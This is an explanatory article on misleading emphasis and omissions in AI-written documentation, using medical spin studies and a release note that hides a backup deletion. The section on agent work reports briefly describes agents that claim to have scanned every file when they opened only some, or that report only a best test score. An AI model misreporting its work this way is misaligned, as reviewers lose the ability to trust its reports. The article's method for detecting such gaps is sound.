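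*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a trial of two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The main question was how long patients went before the disease got worse, and the trial found no statistically significant difference. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was at least as effective as treatment B, with results that slightly favoured A. It also reported that, among patients whose cancer responded, the response typically lasted 19.0 months with A and 10.8 months with B.

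Other researchers had rewritten this abstract without the spin. The new version concluded that A was not more effective than B. It left out the comparison of 19.0 and 10.8 months, and added that 35.4% of patients on A and 33.5% of patients on B had died by the time of the analysis. Both versions gave the same result for the main question.

Much spin consists of misleading emphasis and wording, but it can also include claims that go too far, such as calling two treatments equally good because a trial found no difference between them. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. Twenty used optimistic language for unfavourable results and 12 emphasized secondary results, while only five made unsupported claims of equivalence. Some trials did more than one of these.

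In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) ran a randomized trial of how spin affects readers. They took abstracts of cancer trials whose conclusions were favourable even though the trials had found no significant effect on the main outcome, and prepared a version of each without spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians didn't know what the experiment was testing.

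Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval was 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small or fairly substantial. They were also more interested in reading the full article.

These readers should have been hard to mislead, because they had written papers about clinical trials, run trials or reviewed grant applications. The group that read abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. Perhaps some of them sensed that something was wrong with the abstract, but the group still gave the treatment a better rating.

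People without medical training may be easier to influence. In all three experiments in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, patients and caregivers gave ratings that were 1.7 to 2.3 points higher after reading stories with spin. For stories about larger randomized trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without it.

However, a doctor who rates a treatment slightly higher after reading an abstract might still not prescribe it. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (2017) reviewed 35 reports and found only two that examined how spin affects readers' interpretation, and only one of those looked at actual decisions.

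The clinicians could have discounted the favourable conclusion because they could see the main result. A user reading the release note can't do that because the note contains no information about the deletion. Its misleading emphasis is therefore probably harder to detect than spin in a medical abstract. However, a cautious administrator can test an upgrade on a spare computer first, which is much easier than repeating a cancer trial.

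### Models that read spin and pass it on

If emphasis influences people, a team might ask a language model to review the text instead. Yun and colleagues tested how 22 models responded to spin. They gave the models 30 of the abstracts from the research on clinicians, along with the 30 rewritten versions, and asked the same five questions the clinicians had answered.

Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. Every model was more susceptible than the clinicians.

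Many of the models could recognize spin when asked about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, although the average for all the models was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models that were good at recognizing spin were still more influenced by it than the clinicians were. An LLM judge may therefore be misled by emphasis that it could have identified as misleading if asked.

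Asking the models in a single prompt to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average difference to 1.14 points. This helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. All 22 models are from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

The models also passed the spin on. Yun and colleagues had them rewrite the abstracts in language simple enough for ten-year-olds. Three models then rated the treatments based on these simpler versions, and their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the model, when the original abstract had spin. No people rated the summaries, so this is weaker evidence about patients than the experiments with news stories.

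Similarly, if a developer describes the retention change in the list of code changes as a small adjustment, the model that writes the release note may keep that description, and a second model that checks the note may accept it.

Models can also change the tone of a source that had no spin. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize product reviews and news interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

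Some changes made things sound less positive. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In news interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. The models in the study were small or old even for 2025, and some of the changes could be labelling errors by GPT-4o mini.

Alessa and colleagues didn't test how these changes affected readers of the summaries. They assumed an effect because older psychological research shows that people choose differently when the wording of a problem changes. The experiments on spin make that assumption plausible, but they used text that researchers had chosen or edited because of its spin, so an ordinary AI summary might have a smaller effect.

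### Is missing documentation less harmful than wrong documentation?

There is still a good argument for concentrating on false statements. Macedo and Costa cite an experiment in which incorrect documentation harmed language models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. If that is true generally, a team with little time should correct errors before omissions.

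In the experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote tests that predicted what each of 164 short functions would do. The share of correct tests served as a measure of understanding. In the condition with wrong documentation, each function had a comment from a different function.

| Share of correct tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 44.7% | 78.5% |
| Comment from a different function | 22.1% | 68.1% |

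Adding the correct comments made no statistically significant difference compared with having none. Removing some lines from them also had little effect on GPT-4.

But the experiment used comments about entirely different functions, which is a much worse error than most wrong documentation contains. The models could also see the code in every condition, and the functions were short, so they could work out what a missing comment would have told them. In Arman and Molybog's tests, documentation likewise made little difference when an agent could see the file it had to fix, but a great deal when it couldn't. People who read a release note before upgrading are usually in the same position as the agent that couldn't see the file.

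A newer result suggests that completeness can matter. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents Documentary, a tool that tries to document code both accurately and completely. With its documentation, a model predicted function outputs 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately than with documentation written by people or by another tool. Developers also found Documentary's version more useful than the original documentation for understanding and editing code. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from completeness rather than accuracy.

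There is less evidence about people who read AI-written documentation. In *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024), students and professional developers answered questions about code before and after they generated documentation for it. The documentation helped the less experienced participants, but it had mixed effects on professionals and sometimes confused them. Participants could also answer that they didn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as incorrect. This is reasonable for a comprehension test, but a reader who correctly noticed a gap got the same score as one who guessed wrong.

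## How missing and misplaced information can be measured

A checker that reads only the release note can't discover that the note leaves out the deletion of old backups. It has to compare the note with a *must-know list* of the facts a given reader must take away, written by somebody who hasn't yet read the note. Coverage is the share of those facts that the note conveys. It is a form of recall, whereas claim accuracy is a form of precision.

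### Scoring a text against a list of facts

In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004, several people summarize the same documents, and annotators pick out the facts in their summaries. Each fact's weight is the number of these summaries that include it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts.

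Measuring missing information takes a lot of human work, so models now do much of it. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), a model lists the key facts of a conversation, then reviews the list and removes any it labels inessential. People re-examine the removed facts. The study measures completeness as the share of key facts that the summary conveys.

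For the backup tool, a must-know list for ordinary users might have five facts, each weighted by how much harm a reader could suffer from not knowing it.

| Must-know fact | Weight | In the release note? |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading permanently deletes backups older than 30 days, unless the user sets a longer limit first | 5 | No |
| The default limit is now 30 days | 3 | Yes |
| Unplugging a drive during a backup no longer causes a crash | 2 | Yes |
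| Backups of many small files run faster | 1 | Yes |
| The command-line version has a quiet mode | 1 | Yes |

The note conveys four of the five facts, so its plain coverage is 80%. Weighted coverage is

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{f} w_f\, c(f)}{\sum_{f} w_f}$$

where $w_f$ is the weight of fact $f$, and $c(f)$ is 1 if the text conveys it and 0 otherwise. The note gets 7 of the 12 points, or 58%. Unlike in the claim accuracy score, the weights matter here, because the missing fact is on the list.

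The weights also make the score less sensitive to how somebody splits up the facts. Somebody could split the first fact into three: the limit applies to existing backups, the tool permanently deletes the old ones, and users can prevent this. Plain coverage would then fall from 80% to 57% (four of seven), although the note hasn't changed. If the three facts share the original weight of 5, weighted coverage stays at 58%.

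Even a weighted total can rank notes badly. A note that contained only the deletion warning would score 5 of 12, or 42%, below the original note's 58%, even though it would save people's backups. The score is therefore most useful alongside a list of the missing facts, because a team that sees only "58%" can't tell whether the note left out the deletion or several small improvements.

### How far a reader has to go

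Coverage doesn't depend on where a fact appears. A simple way to measure its place is the share of the text that comes before its first mention:

$$p(f) = \frac{\text{words before the first mention of } f}{\text{words in the whole text}}$$

This formula is an illustration rather than an established measure. In the release note, 194 of the 200 words come before the retention line, so its position is 97%. Moving the line to the top changes its position to 0%, but weighted coverage stays at 58% because the note still doesn't mention the deletion.

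Now suppose an editor adds a 40-word warning about the deletion to the end of the note. Weighted coverage rises to 100%. But 200 of the 240 words come before the warning, so a reader has to get through 83% of the note to reach it.

The share can be misleading too. If the editor added another 200 words about menus and themes after the warning, the warning's position would improve from 83% to 45%, although readers would still have to read 200 words to reach it. The plain word count is probably better for people who spend the same half minute on every document. Neither number reflects headings or wording, so a warning worded as "retention defaults adjusted to 30 days" would get a perfect score for position if it were in the first line.

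Some checks already collect the information this measure needs. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) includes an evaluation prompt that instructs a model to judge whether each key fact can be inferred from a summary and, if so, to list the relevant lines. Those line numbers would also show how early each fact appears.

Another approach is to ask an LLM judge about emphasis directly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question about whether a summary accurately reflects the "relative importance or prominence of key points" in the source. This is the right kind of question, but a judge answering it takes the source's own emphasis as correct. If a developer describes the retention change as a small adjustment near the end of a list of code changes, the judge should answer yes for a note that does the same. For the person with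 three years of backups, the judge has to compare the note with the must-know list instead.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

Someone still has to decide which facts go on the list. Hospitals can partly answer that question from their archives, which hold decades of doctors' summaries of patients' stays.

Hospitals also have a good reason to look for omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-generated summaries of patient records and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 statements the record didn't support (hallucinations). The paper's system, also called OmitEHR, looks for omissions in the section of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay, and it doesn't need a doctor's summary of the same stay for comparison.

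The researchers first built a model of salience from 5,000 past hospital stays. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes with the summary a clinician had written at the time. It gave a sentence a 2 if the summary stated it directly, a 1 if the summary reflected it indirectly, and a 0 if the summary didn't reflect it. Sentences that got a 1 or a 2, about 36% of the total, counted as salient. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict salience from each sentence's wording, its place in the record, and the sentences around it.

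For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes by predicted salience and keeps the top $K$. Another language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of these. The candidate omissions are

$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \text{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s,\hat{B}) = 0\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sentences in the record and $\hat{B}$ is the AI-written summary. The salience score $f_{\text{sal}}$ doesn't depend on the summary. The coverage score $f_{\text{cov}}$ uses the same labels of 0, 1 and 2. A candidate is a sentence that a clinician would probably have included but that the summary doesn't reflect.

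A larger $K$ can catch more omissions, but it costs more and gives people more to review. Lin and colleagues set $K$ to 100, although the average record in their test set had about 220 salient sentences. The model's top 100 sentences contained 52% of a record's salient sentences on average, and its top 400 contained 92%. When they retrained the model to find only the sentences that the clinician's summary had stated directly, its top 100 contained 78.5% of them.

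To test the results, two clinicians reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 stays. They saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a similar system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance instead of the trained model. The clinicians didn't know which system had produced each candidate.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
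| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR took under 20 seconds per summary and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the model that checked coverage. Having a language model judge every sentence cost about six times as much.

The clinicians still rejected many of OmitEHR's candidates, usually because they considered the information unimportant. They also disagreed with each other about 28% of the candidates. The review can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because nobody went through the full records, which had about 580 sentences each. The review is therefore good evidence that the summaries left out important information, but not that OmitEHR finds most of it.

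The evidence that OmitEHR ranks sentences better than a language model is also limited. On the AUC-ROC scale, where guessing scores 50, OmitEHR scored 82.8 and GPT-5-mini 80.6, but GPT-5-mini had also produced the labels for that test. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR scored 82.0 and GPT-5-mini 85.7, a difference that could be due to chance. OmitEHR did look better when only directly stated sentences counted as salient.

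A sentence's position in the record barely predicted its salience, with a score of 53.7. If software is similar, a generator that keeps the order of its source is ordering information by a very poor guide to importance.

In software documentation, old release notes could replace the clinicians' summaries. Each release has a list of code changes and a note that a person wrote about them, so a model could learn which changes people mention. Notes from before language models became common would be best, because language models may have written some of the later ones.

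However, there would be much less training data. A project might have a hundred past releases rather than thousands, and perhaps only one that deleted users' files, so the data would have to come from many projects. People also write bad release notes, and a model trained on them learns what writers included, which may differ from what users needed. The model might learn more about harmful omissions from corrections that a team published after complaints, or warnings that it added to an old note, than from the original notes.

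OmitEHR also cannot find information that is missing from the source. If the list of code changes never mentions what happens to existing backups, there is no sentence about it to rank.

### Rebuilding code from its documentation

Some researchers test documentation by having a model use it. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a documentation generator called MemDocAgent and tests whether a model can rebuild code from its pages. The researchers delete the body of a function but keep its *signature*, which gives its name and inputs. A model then rewrites the function using only the signature and the documentation. The researchers put the new function into the program and run the human-written tests for the original.

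The evaluation used 564 test cases for 312 functions in 20 Python projects. The table gives the average first-attempt success rate for two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini wrote all the generated documentation.

| Documentation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only the signature | 13.1% |
| The project's own comment on the function | 17.5% |
| DocAgent | 26.2% |
| RepoAgent, another generator | 34.9% |
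| MemDocAgent, page on the function only | 41.9% |
| MemDocAgent, with pages on the module and the whole project | 46.9% |

Surprisingly, comments written by people barely helped. Bae and colleagues explain that programmers keep these comments short on purpose, while the generators write much more. MemDocAgent is even instructed to include a flowchart of a function's main decisions and loops, which is close to the code itself. The test therefore mainly measures whether the documentation has enough detail to rebuild the code, and a programmer who only wants to call the function may prefer the short comment.

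This test is good at finding behaviour that the documentation leaves out. If the page on "remove_expired" says only that the function handles old backups, a model might write code that moves them to an archive, and a test that checks that they were deleted will fail. But if no test includes a backup older than 30 days, the rebuilt function could pass without deleting anything.

Bae and colleagues also count how many of the names in the code appear in its documentation, which they call *entity coverage*. DocAgent's Existence Ratio does the reverse, checking names in the documentation against the code. Documentation generated by RepoAgent, running on GPT-5-mini, included every name but scored only 0.449 out of 1 for helpfulness with an LLM judge. CodeWiki, which generates high-level pages, covered 58% of the names and scored 0.708. Full coverage therefore doesn't guarantee helpfulness, although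 the two systems produce such different kinds of pages that these scores don't compare them fairly.

### Turning official documentation into a checklist

Hoang and colleagues scored CodeWiki and its competitors with a *rubric*, a weighted list of requirements. They had three models read a project's official documentation and write rubrics for it, then merged the results. The requirements form a tree, with broad areas at the top and specific points at the bottom. Three judge models searched the generated documentation for each specific point and decided yes or no. Each point's score is the average of those decisions, and every higher level is a weighted average of the level below it:

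$$S(n) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(c_i)\, S(c_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(c_i)}$$

$S(n)$ is the score of an area, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the items directly below it, and $w(c_i)$ is the weight of each item.

Across seven projects, CodeWiki scored 68.79% on average and DeepWiki 64.06%, while two open-source alternatives scored about 50% or less. Results varied widely by project. For Puppeteer, a tool for controlling web browsers, CodeWiki met 74 of 82 requirements and DeepWiki met 60. DeepWiki outscored CodeWiki on the two projects written in C and C++.

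For Logstash, a tool that processes data such as server logs, CodeWiki and DeepWiki each met 38 of 57 requirements, but CodeWiki scored 57.90% and DeepWiki 54.80%. The difference probably comes from how the requirements were weighted, though the judges may also have disagreed on some points.

A tree of requirements can make an important fact count for very little. Suppose a rubric for the backup tool divides weight equally at each level, with storage as one of four areas, retention as one of three topics under storage, and the deletion as one of two points under retention. The deletion counts for 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 4% of the total. Documentation that left it out could still score 96%, whereas it would have lost 42 points under the flat list of five facts.

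The next table applies both kinds of test to four possible faults in the backup tool's documentation.

| Fault | Does rebuilding the code reveal it? | Does a rubric from official documentation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for deleting old backups is missing | Yes, if a test checks for it | Yes, if the official pages contain the rule |
| The reason for the 30-day limit is missing | No | Yes, if the official pages give the reason |
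| A feature appears without the warning that it is unreleased | No | Yes, if the official pages have the warning |
| The deletion warning is on the last page | No | No |

Because the rubric is based on official documentation written by people, it can include knowledge that isn't in the code. But this also means the benchmark works only for projects that already have good documentation, and the people most likely to need a generator tend to have little documentation to compare its pages with.

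### When leaving something out is right

If every missing fact lowers the score, the highest-scoring release note is a complete copy of the list of code changes. Adeola (2026) encountered this problem in *Focus On Facts* with an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two texts are.

The original model gave too much weight to wording. Given a text, a rewrite that kept all its facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, it rated the near-copy as more similar to the text 99.58% of the time. Adeola trained a new version, FOF-80M, to rate the rewrite as more similar. This raised the success rate from 0.42% to 29.37%, though the new version still got most comparisons wrong.

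The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact, so FOF-80M also learned to treat missing information as a difference. Experts gave one summary of a football article 5 out of 5 for consistency with its source, but FOF-80M gave it a similarity of only 0.4492. The summary had only left out some details. Adeola calls this the *omission penalty*. The score is low for FOF-80M, which gave pairs of contradictory sentences an average of 0.8042 in another test.

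The same thing happened across 1,600 news summaries. Training the model to notice missing facts lowered the correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of consistency from 0.2061 to 0.0198. For relevance, which is closer to whether a summary chose the right content, the correlation fell from 0.4124 to 0.1204. The original model wasn't good at judging either quality, and after the training it was nearly useless for judging summaries.

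A short must-know list avoids most of this problem, because leaving out the library that draws the progress bar doesn't lower coverage. But the list doesn't discourage a writer from mentioning the library. The study of conversation summaries therefore also measures conciseness, the share of sentences that convey a key fact. Four of the release note's ten items are on the must-know list, so its conciseness is 40%. Removing the two items about the colour theme would raise that to 50% without lowering coverage.

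Completeness and conciseness can conflict. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* uses separate prompts to tell a model to favour completeness, favour conciseness, or balance the two. The right choice depends on how much a missing fact would harm the reader. For an upgrade that deletes files, completeness matters more, because losing files is much worse than reading an extra sentence.

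### Lists written by models

If a model ranks the colour theme above the deletion when it writes the note, it may do the same when it writes the must-know list, and the note would then get full marks. Asking a model to check the list doesn't necessarily help. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) uses one prompt to extract the key facts and another to validate them. Validation can remove a bad fact, but somebody also has to look for facts the first prompt missed. The study of conversation summaries has a similar gap, because people can restore a fact the model rejected but won't see one it never proposed.

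A rubric generated by another company's model might include different requirements. Hoang and colleagues compared rubrics that different models generated for the same project and reported 73.65% agreement in meaning. For every requirement in one rubric, a program found the most similar one in the other and scored how similar the two were in wording and meaning. The 73.65% is the average of those scores. Different requirements for the same project can still be fairly similar, so it is hard to tell from the average how much the rubrics had in common.

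An average like this also hardly changes when one important item is missing. Suppose two rubrics have 50 requirements each, and only one rubric includes the deletion. If the closest match for that requirement scores 30% instead of 74%, the overall agreement falls by less than half a percentage point. Hoang and colleagues also report 70.84% agreement in structure, but this measure covers only the depth of the trees, the number of items and the spread of weights. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the rubrics thoroughly by hand.

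Even close agreement wouldn't show that the models were right, since different models tend to keep similar information when they summarize. The clinicians' review of OmitEHR is better evidence that a second model can find real gaps in the first one's work, because people judged what the second model had found. Gemini wrote the summaries, and GPT-5-mini's choices of important sentences led to 3.32 confirmed omissions per summary.

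But the model trained on clinicians' past choices led to 5.64, and to about four times as many of the omissions that both clinicians confirmed. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. It also had to judge importance without examples of what clinicians had included before. A second model would be in roughly the same position if it were given only the backup tool's code and asked what the tool's users need to know.

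## How to review AI-written documentation for emphasis

A reviewer who starts by reading the backup tool's release note will probably check whether each line is true. They will learn a lot about the ten things the note mentions but nothing about the deletion. To review for emphasis, the reviewer therefore has to work out what the reader needs before seeing the draft.

The table lists the steps in order. The times are guesses for the 200-word release note. They total about two and a half hours without the last row, which applies only to work reports.

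| Step | Time | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the reader and their decision | 5 minutes | Professional practice |
| Write the must-know list | 1 hour | Professional practice, and experiments on AI checkers |
| Read only the title, headings and first paragraph | 5 minutes | Reasoning, with indirect support from the experiments on spin |
| Mark each must-know fact as stated, buried or absent | 10 minutes | Experiments on AI checkers of medical notes |
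| Question whatever the draft makes prominent | 15 minutes | Reasoning from cases such as Codebook |
| Watch somebody use the text | 1 hour | Professional practice |
| Compare a work report's stated scope with the log | 15 minutes | Reasoning, based on how researchers measure unread files |

### Decide what matters before opening the draft

For the release note, the reader is somebody who already has backups and is deciding whether to upgrade today and what to do first. "Users" would be too broad, because a new user has no old backups to lose. Describing the reader this precisely takes a few minutes, and the rest of the review depends on it. If a page serves two kinds of reader who face different decisions, it may need two openings.

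In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), a study of ten data workers, six changed the length of generated summaries to suit their audience, and five changed the order or formatting. Some also explained why a result mattered and what to do about it.

The reviewer next builds the must-know list from several sources. The change history shows that the new version sets a limit and deletes files. A maintainer can explain that the deletion happens the first time the program starts. Support tickets show that many people keep backups for years and that the last change to this setting made them furious, so the reviewer gives the deletion the highest weight. A documentation generator often has only some of this information. According to Workroom Productions' *Using DeepWiki as a Tester*, DeepWiki reads a project's code and documentation but not its reported issues or records of decisions.

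Technical writers describe similar methods in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Recording of Coffee and Content episode*, a webinar about AI-generated documentation. The host, Scott Abel, helped a client give its support tickets and help pages to a language model, which listed questions the pages couldn't answer. They wrote the missing content and ran the comparison again, and the model could then answer from the documentation. Tom Johnson, who documents programming interfaces, uses a script to generate reference pages from the code and compares the old and new pages at each release to see what changed. Both methods use a model to find material for the list, which is probably safer than asking it to decide what belongs there.

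The weights need written definitions. For example, a 5 could mean that readers who don't know the fact may lose something they can't get back, a 3 that they may have to change a setting, and a 1 that they would only miss a convenience. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two language models agreed hardly better than chance about the importance of medical details, with a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With written definitions, two models reached 0.662. The improvement is large, but the models and the details also differed, so the definitions may not explain all of it.

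Copying the list from an older page that a person wrote can save an hour, but the list will have the same gaps as that page. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one of the two collections, the notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each, and more than half of those discrepancies were missing facts. Old release notes may be better or worse than these clinical notes.

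The list fails if none of its contributors know about the deletion. One way to reduce that risk is to ask the maintainer what the release could do to somebody who isn't expecting it. Asking what is new may lead the maintainer to talk about the colour theme instead.

### Read only what a hurried reader would read

Next, the reviewer reads only the title, headings and first paragraph, and writes down what a reader would conclude from them. In the release note, the only heading and the first paragraph are about the new theme, so a reader could fairly conclude that the update is cosmetic and can be installed now. That conclusion contradicts the must-know list, so the reviewer has found a serious fault within minutes, without checking any claims.

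The experiments on spin support this step indirectly, because favourable emphasis raised clinicians' opinion of a treatment even when they could see the main result. The experiments didn't test whether writing down a first impression helps reviewers find misleading emphasis.

This step conflicts with the previous one, because somebody who has just written the must-know list knows about the deletion and can't easily read the opening as a stranger would. It is better to give the opening to a colleague who hasn't seen the list and ask what they would do next. If nobody is available, the reviewer can at least write down only the conclusions they can trace to particular words or headings.

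A language model might be able to do this reading too. Fabrizio Ferri-Benedetti, the other guest in the webinar, built a tool that simulates readers such as beginners and checks whether a document is clear to them. In the spin experiments, emphasis swayed models much more than it swayed clinicians. That makes models worse at judging documents, but it might make them useful for finding out what impression an opening gives. This is speculation, and a model's response could differ from a user's impression.

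### Mark each fact as stated, buried or absent

Now the reviewer reads the whole draft and marks each fact on the list as *stated*, *buried* or *absent*. A fact is stated if the reader will find it, in plain words, before they need it. It is buried if the text contains it but a hurried reader would miss it because of its place or wording. Otherwise it is absent.

The deletion is absent from the release note. The note's placement and wording both bury the 30-day default. The crash fix, the faster backups and the quiet mode are stated fairly late in the note, but this does no harm because nobody has to know about them before upgrading.

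This step has the best experimental support. Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could find omissions in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs, each containing a good note and a faulty copy. Most of the copies had one fact removed, and the rest had something added or altered. They then counted how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the good note. Guessing would succeed half the time.

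| Fault in the copy | How often eight kinds of judge scored it lower |
|---|---|
| Something added or altered | 79% to 94% |
| A fact removed | 50% to 63% |

Documentation reviewers normally have no complete copy to compare with. When the eight judges saw one note at a time, none of them flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Rewording the prompt didn't fix this, and neither did combining several judgements by vote.

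It helped to list the facts in the transcript and then ask about each one separately. The researchers say this is because a question like "Does the note mention that upgrading deletes existing backups?" gives the model something specific to check, while "Is anything missing?" does not.

| Method | Notes with omissions it flagged | Complete notes it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Several prompts, with a separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
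| One long prompt with the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Only about a third of the improvement came from having a list. The rest came from asking for a separate yes or no on each fact, so a reviewer should check the must-know facts one at a time rather than skim the list and decide that the draft covers it.

Even the better method missed most omissions, which is a good reason not to hand the whole step to a model. Human reviewers may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as they caught other planted errors, though that doesn't mean they caught many of either. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs such checks, so someone independent should repeat the experiment.

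Both methods failed on notes that had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere. Documentation often has this problem. The backup tool's manual could explain the deletion on the settings page but leave it out of the upgrade instructions. A checker that searches the whole manual would find the fact and pass it. The reviewer should therefore write where the fact appears next to each mark, and ask whether the reader would see it there before acting.

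### Question whatever the draft puts first

After looking for things that deserve more prominence, the reviewer looks for things that deserve less. For each item that the draft puts first, gives a heading or recommends, the reviewer asks whether it is released, whether anybody supports it, and whether enough readers need it. A maintainer can usually answer these questions in a minute per item.

A reviewer who asked whether the VS Code extension for Codebook had been released would have cut DeepWiki's advice to install Codebook through it. Asking whether enough readers need Buck would have led the reviewer to move it further down the page about LibreOffice's build system, since a newcomer can compile LibreOffice without it.

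The colour theme passes all three questions. It is released, the team supports it, and everybody who opens the program will see it. But it shouldn't come first. The questions can only show that an item doesn't deserve a prominent place, so reviewers need the must-know list to decide which item deserves the most prominent one.

It makes sense to ask how many people will use a feature, but it is dangerous to judge a warning only by how many people it affects, because the harm to each person matters as well. Perhaps only one user in twenty has old backups they want to keep. An editor who considered only that number might move the warning about their deletion further down.

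### Watch somebody use the text

The last check on the release note is to give it to someone who knows nothing else about the new version and watch them do the task. Documentation editors already do something similar. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, Andrew calls them "customer zero" because they work through a tutorial themselves to make sure each step is clear. She also complains that experts now send her team text polished by AI tools, which makes its faults easier to miss.

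For the release note, the reviewer could set up a spare computer with copies of three years of backups and ask the tester to install the new version as they would at home. The reviewer shouldn't mention backups beforehand, because that would warn the tester, and shouldn't help with the installation. If the tester reads about the theme and clicks "upgrade", the note is clearly misleading.

One tester may not be enough. If a fraction $p$ of readers would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of $n$ testers makes it is

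$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a third of readers would miss a warning, one tester would reveal the problem a third of the time, three testers about 70% of the time, and five about 87%. This assumes that the testers resemble real readers and behave normally while being watched. People may well read more carefully in front of a colleague, so a tester noticing the warning is weaker evidence about real readers than a tester missing it.

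The test also covers only the task the reviewer chose. If the spare computer had no old backups on it, the task would run without problems and the reviewer would learn nothing about the deletion.

### The rewritten opening

The backup tool's release note could now begin like this:

> **Upgrading deletes backups older than 30 days**
>
> The first time this version starts, it permanently deletes every backup more than 30 days old, unless you have already set your own limit. To keep older backups, you can open the settings in your current version before you upgrade and set a limit longer than the age of your oldest backup.

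The new opening has 60 words including the heading, two fewer than the original note had about the theme. The ending is long because a tester with three years of backups, if told only to "set a longer limit", might choose 60 days and still lose nearly everything.

The old retention line can follow as "The tool now keeps backups for 30 days by default." The crash fix and the other improvements come next, with the theme in a single line near the end. Somebody should then check the new text against the code, because an editor can introduce a false statement while fixing the emphasis.

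Writing such an opening may also convince the team that the problem is in the program rather than the documentation. That heading, unlike the original note, could reasonably lead a maintainer to decide that the program should ask before it deletes anything.

### Compare an agent's report with its log

The same steps apply to a work report. Its reader is usually deciding whether to accept the work, so the must-know list should also include what the agent didn't do, which tests failed and what the user still has to check.

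A reviewer can also compare the coverage claimed in the report with the log. In the earlier example, an agent had to check fifty code changes in the backup tool but read only thirty. The reviewer, or a short script, can compare the full list of changes with those the agent opened to find the twenty it missed, which include the deletion. If the report doesn't mention those twenty, the reviewer can send the report back or read the changes.

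The verbs in the report need attention too. An agent that says it "compiled" or "scanned" every file may not have opened them all. If the report gives a test score, the log should show how many times the agent ran the test, since the agent may have reported only the best result.

OverclaimBench found agents' silent gaps by the same kind of subtraction, so the method can reveal them. The study did not test it as a routine for human reviewers. The method is also limited because the log shows that an agent opened a file, but not that it understood the contents. Reviewers can't use it if their tool keeps no log or hides it.

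### What medicine, advertising and securities law require

Some fields decide what a document must emphasize before anyone drafts it. Medical journals, for example, have a checklist for the abstracts of clinical trials, which is in effect a must-know list. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues published it in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (2008) because many readers judge a trial by its abstract alone. They started with 27 possible items, asked journal editors, researchers and health professionals to rate them in three rounds, and settled the final list after a meeting.

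According to the checklist, authors should name the outcome the trial was mainly designed to measure, even if the abstract is about something else. They should give the trial's status, including the reason if it stopped early, and describe important side effects or state that there were none.

That last rule could also apply to release notes. If every note had to begin with a line on what upgrading does to existing files, in most notes that line would be "This version doesn't change your existing files." Users could then rely on the line, even if it looked a bit silly in a note about a colour theme, and they would have reason to be suspicious if it were missing. Without the rule, when a note doesn't mention existing files, they can't tell whether there is nothing to report or nobody thought about it. A work report could have a similar line for files the agent didn't open.

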